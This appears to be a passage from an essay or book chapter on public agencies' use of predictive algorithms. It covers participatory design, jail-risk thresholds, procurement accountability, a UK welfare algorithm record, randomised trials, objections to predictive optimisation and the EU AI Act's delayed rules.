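The people affected by a system can help decide how much each goal should count. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues describe an attempt at this with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers drive surplus food to organisations that feed people. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff helped design the software that chose where each donation should go.

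Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. The researchers used these choices to build a model of each person's priorities. Each model then ranked the possible recipients for a donation, and a voting rule gave each recipient points based on its place in each ranking.

Participants felt that the models represented their views. When the researchers ran the software on past donations, it favoured needier recipients more than the staff had, without making the journeys less efficient. The staff also learned from the exercise that some of their own decisions had been inconsistent.

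This was a small project among people who broadly wanted the same thing. Even so, the participants had to decide how much each group's votes should count, and they gave the charity's staff the most weight. Claimants and taxpayers would probably find it harder to agree on the weights. A benefits agency would also have to give participants real power. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients criticised Smart Check, but the city still made the decision.

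Comparing actual options is a good way to find out what people value. Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials can't say in general how much accuracy they would give up for speed. They find out by choosing between particular policies, and the answer changes from one decision to the next. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) calls this a serious difficulty for software whose goals must be set in advance. Narayanan suggests that agencies may have to discuss values while they build and test a model, when they can see what each choice would do.

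Surveys can reach more people. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked respondents whether they would rather be the victim of a certain crime or spend a certain time in jail. Let $J$ be the harm of the jail term, $V$ the harm of the crime, and $p$ the chance that a defendant would commit it if released. Jailing the defendant prevents more harm than it causes only when

$$pV > J, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{J}{V}.$$

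If a month in jail is half as bad as a serious assault, jailing a defendant for a month is justified only if the defendant has more than a 50% chance of committing a serious assault that month. Stevenson and Mayson found that people consider even short jail terms so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify them.

This result depends on counting harm to the defendant and harm to the victim equally. Many people would give less weight to the suffering of someone who would have committed the assault. But nobody can identify that person in advance, and most people jailed at a 30% risk would have harmed no one.

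### Buying software and making policy

An agency can't openly decide how to weigh false positives against false negatives if it doesn't know that its software already does so. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, report that agencies buying these systems usually have no say in how the vendor balances the two. Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Eric Loomis challenged its use in his sentencing in Wisconsin, partly because of how it might treat gender. The case reached the state's supreme court, but the judges never established how COMPAS used gender, which the state seems to have left to the vendor.

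Wisconsin was not unusual. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six programs. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and details of how it was developed. Most had no record of what problem the software was meant to solve or how anyone would measure its success.

American procurement law generally lets only losing bidders challenge a contract. Mulligan and Bamberger would instead apply the administrative law that governs other policy decisions, which forbids "arbitrary and capricious" action. An agency would have to take expert advice, give its reasons and let the public comment. They also recommend *contestable design*, software that shows users which value judgments it contains and lets them challenge and change those judgments. A fraud officer might see how many more honest people the agency would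 investigate if it lowered the threshold.

All this takes time, and an agency can't hold a consultation every time it retrains a model. Mulligan and Bamberger would reserve the full process for choices that limit officials' later discretion or settle a question of values. That is sensible, although a routine technical update can turn out to do either.

#### What the British record leaves out

The British government asks departments to publish a standard record of the algorithms they use. The Department for Work and Pensions published one in December 2025 for the model that screens requests for Universal Credit advances. According to the record, the model estimates the probability of fraud from claim details and the outcomes of past requests, and no outside company was involved. Before the department had the model, it required every claimant to attend an appointment in person.

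The department withheld 17 entries under a law enforcement exemption in freedom of information law. The withheld entries include how often it uses the model, the type of model, the training data, and how complete and representative those data are. The record does not include the threshold or the share of referrals that were false alarms.

The department has a fair argument for keeping some of this secret, since fraudsters could use the threshold or a list of warning signs to avoid detection. A statement about whether the data were representative seems harder to exploit. An independent auditor could check the sensitive details in private.

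Claimants can appeal against a refusal in the normal way, but the department has no separate process for challenging the model. Caseworkers don't know which requests the model referred, so they can't tell claimants why the department picked them. An appeal also doesn't help someone whose advance arrived late because of a mistaken referral.

### Testing what happens to people

Even a well-documented system may do no good. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues argue in *Bridging the gap* that agencies should judge a system by whether it leads to decisions that achieve the policy's aims, instead of by the accuracy of its predictions.

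Suppose a school has one place on a tutoring scheme. One student has an 80% chance of leaving early because his family plans to move, and tutoring would lower it only to 78%. Another has a 40% chance because she is struggling, and tutoring would lower it to 20%. If the school ranks students by risk, it gives the place to the first student even when its predictions are perfectly accurate, although tutoring would lower the second student's risk by ten times as much.

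The school could find out by giving places to some students at random and comparing them with the rest. A benefits agency could randomly choose which offices use a new system, then compare how much money they overpaid, how many families went without income and how many appeals succeeded. This would also test how staff respond to the system, which a test of a score alone cannot predict. When Kentucky introduced a risk score for bail, it helped white defendants more than Black ones overall, although the two groups gained about equally within any one county. According to Narayanan, this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban areas did.

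Trials can also show that an agency doesn't need a prediction at all. Some people miss court because they forget, and a reminder is much kinder to them than jail. When researchers in New York texted people reminders of their court dates, missed appearances fell by about a fifth.

Rare harms are hard to detect in a trial. Suppose 2% of families run out of money for food under the present system and 2.5% would under the new one. A trial would need about 14,000 families in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Department for Work and Pensions could run a trial that large, but a small council could not. And if the trial shows that the new system saves money and leaves more families hungry, somebody still has to decide whether to keep it.

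### Not predicting individuals at all

Wang and colleagues, who coined the term "predictive optimisation", argue that people have accepted such systems because developers promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency, but that the systems generally can't deliver them. Anyone who wants to use one should therefore have to justify it first, whereas at present campaigners have to show that each new system does harm.

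Researchers searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight with serious consequences. These included the tool that Allegheny County uses to decide which families to investigate for child abuse, the hospital tool that predicted costs instead of illness, and COMPAS.

#### Seven objections

Three of their seven objections are that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, as with the tutoring place, that the target may differ from what the agency cares about, and that a system is often used on people unlike those in its training data. The Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, was trained on 1.5 million cases from 300 places. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts there have detained too many people.

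Their fourth objection is that people's lives are hard to predict. COMPAS can use 137 facts about a defendant, but researchers did nearly as well with two. Wang and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Jon Kleinberg and three colleagues to use predictions to help choose who gets a new hip or knee. Replacing the riskiest 10% of patients with safer ones would avoid 10,512 operations on people who would die too soon to benefit. It would also delay operations for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for each futile operation avoided. Wang and colleagues doubt that patients would accept so many mistakes. But other patients would get those operations, so more people would benefit overall.

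The fifth objection is that adjusting a model can reduce a statistical gap between groups without changing what caused it. For instance, Allegheny County's data cover families who use public services but not those who pay for private therapy, so poorer parents are easier to flag.

Proper appeals cost money. People need an explanation, access to their data and someone to review the case, and providing these reduces the savings that made automation attractive. None of the eight systems seemed to offer good enough appeals.

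Finally, people change their behaviour to suit the system. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and most can guess the safe answer. The problem was worse with an American proposal to allocate kidneys by the years of life each patient would gain. Younger patients would have scored higher, so people with failing kidneys would have had less reason to make them last, which was one reason the proposal failed.

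Wang and colleagues found some evidence for each of the seven objections in each of the eight systems, but in 34 of the 56 combinations the evidence was partial or circumstantial. They attribute this largely to secrecy and a lack of research, which is plausible, but the weak evidence still makes the case against the whole category less certain than it looks. They also chose the eight systems because their effects were serious, and did not measure whether each one did worse than the officials or rules it replaced.

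Some predictive systems should need more justification than others. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday has little to justify. The burden of justification should be heavier when a government uses the system, when people can't go elsewhere, and when the result may be a punishment rather than an opportunity.

#### Rules, lotteries and larger budgets

An agency that stops using predictions can return to simple categories. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, the United States gave priority by age, occupation and medical condition. Health workers were vaccinated early, partly because they were at risk and partly because people thought they deserved it. Wang and colleagues point out that everyone could understand these rules, argue about them and work out roughly when their own turn would come.

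Allocating vaccines by simple categories such as age has benefits, but it may have led to more deaths. Narayanan cites a study that found that vaccinating the most socially active people first could save far more lives than starting with the oldest. But that policy would reward people for taking risks and leave the frailest waiting. Categories can also be crude, and well-organised groups can lobby to be included.

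A *partial lottery* chooses at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. It suits research grants or college places when nobody can reliably tell which qualified applicants will do best. It is unsuitable for bail decisions because defendants in the same position have a strong claim to the same treatment.

The agency could also spend the money on helping more people. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, expanding a programme does more good than improving the predictions used to ration it.

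#### Is fairness the wrong thing to ask of an algorithm?

Narayanan argues that it is a category error to call an algorithm fair on the basis of its statistics. Fairness is a property of the whole process, including the officials who use the algorithm, the rules they follow and the appeals they allow. Even if COMPAS were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants, people could still object to jailing anyone for a crime they might commit.

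Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed tests for bias, but a system that chose applicants at random could also pass, and applicants would still have to perform for it. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its product can identify good employees. When journalists added a bookshelf to the background of a candidate's video, one product gave the candidate a much higher score.

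Narayanan thinks many of these systems did harm because people had no real chance to appeal. In other cases, the dispute was political. Amazon chose where to offer free same-day delivery based on cost, and white residents in one city were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in an area that qualified. Statistics can measure that gap, but they can't determine how much responsibility a company has for a country's history of segregation.

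"Category error" seems too strong. The share of honest claimants whom a model flags measures something that happens to real people, and Narayanan accepts that measuring bias has led some companies and police forces to change their systems. But Narayanan is right that a system can pass every statistical test and still treat people unjustly. He wants agencies to measure more, including what appeals and human review cost.

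#### Officials make mistakes too

The best reply to these criticisms is that decisions made by officials alone are often worse. Officials can be inconsistent and biased, and their reasoning is harder to inspect than a formula. In the New York bail simulation, predictions outperformed judges' decisions on several goals at once. A later study found that only 10% of judges did better than an algorithm when they overruled it.

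That figure depends on what the study counted as better. Narayanan notes that judges often overrule a risk score for moral reasons that its designers left out, such as a defendant's youth. Officials can also recognise a case that the rule-makers didn't foresee, whereas a model will apply the same pattern to it, perhaps with high confidence, until somebody notices.

The reply doesn't defeat the demand for justification, but it suggests that officials should face a similar demand. An agency that refuses a risk model should record how its staff decide and test whether they treat similar people alike. If staff do badly on that test, and nobody can offer a workable rule or lottery, a model with a good appeals process may be the fairest option.

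### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these practices compulsory, but later than planned. It classes many systems that public authorities use as *high-risk*, including those that decide who is eligible for benefits. Vendors of these systems will have to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state in the instructions what that level is and how they measured it. Public bodies will have to assess a system's effect on people's rights before first using it.

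These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, as National Law Review and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, both report. That list covers most of the public uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, explains that technical standards and national supervision were not ready.

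Some agencies may have longer to comply. The original Act gave existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) still includes an August 2030 deadline. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that uses only a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

The accuracy rule lets the vendor choose the measure. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines performance as a system's ability "to achieve its intended purpose", and the vendor states that purpose. A company could truthfully declare that its software predicts medical costs very well, even though a hospital wants to know who is ill. For most public uses, vendors will also check their own compliance with the requirements.

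July's regulation makes it easier to report results by group. It lets agencies that use AI process sensitive information, such as a person's ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

### Choosing one system

One objection to using many measures is that an agency can advertise whichever is most flattering. Amsterdam could have quoted only the false discovery rate and said that its first model was harder on Dutch applicants. If two equally good systems differ only by chance on ten independent measures, the one the agency prefers will score better on at least one measure 99.9% of the time.

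An agency that reports several measures could choose the ones that make its system look good. It can guard against this by naming its measures before the test and publishing all the results. Auditors with access to individual cases can then try other measures. A single score needs the same precaution, because somebody can also choose a score that makes the system look good.

A purchaser can often choose a system without a single scale, despite the objection that having to pick one means it may as well admit that it has such a scale. Vendors 3 and 4 both met the benefits agency's requirements. Vendor 3 finds 20 more errors than Vendor 4 and wrongly flags 200 more people, so it is the better choice only if missing an error is more than ten times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. A manager who thinks it is twice as bad and another who thinks it is eight times as bad can both vote for Vendor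 4.

If one of them thinks it is fifteen, someone with the authority will have to choose and explain why. The agency can also buy neither system, which would be right if a trial showed that its current staff do better.
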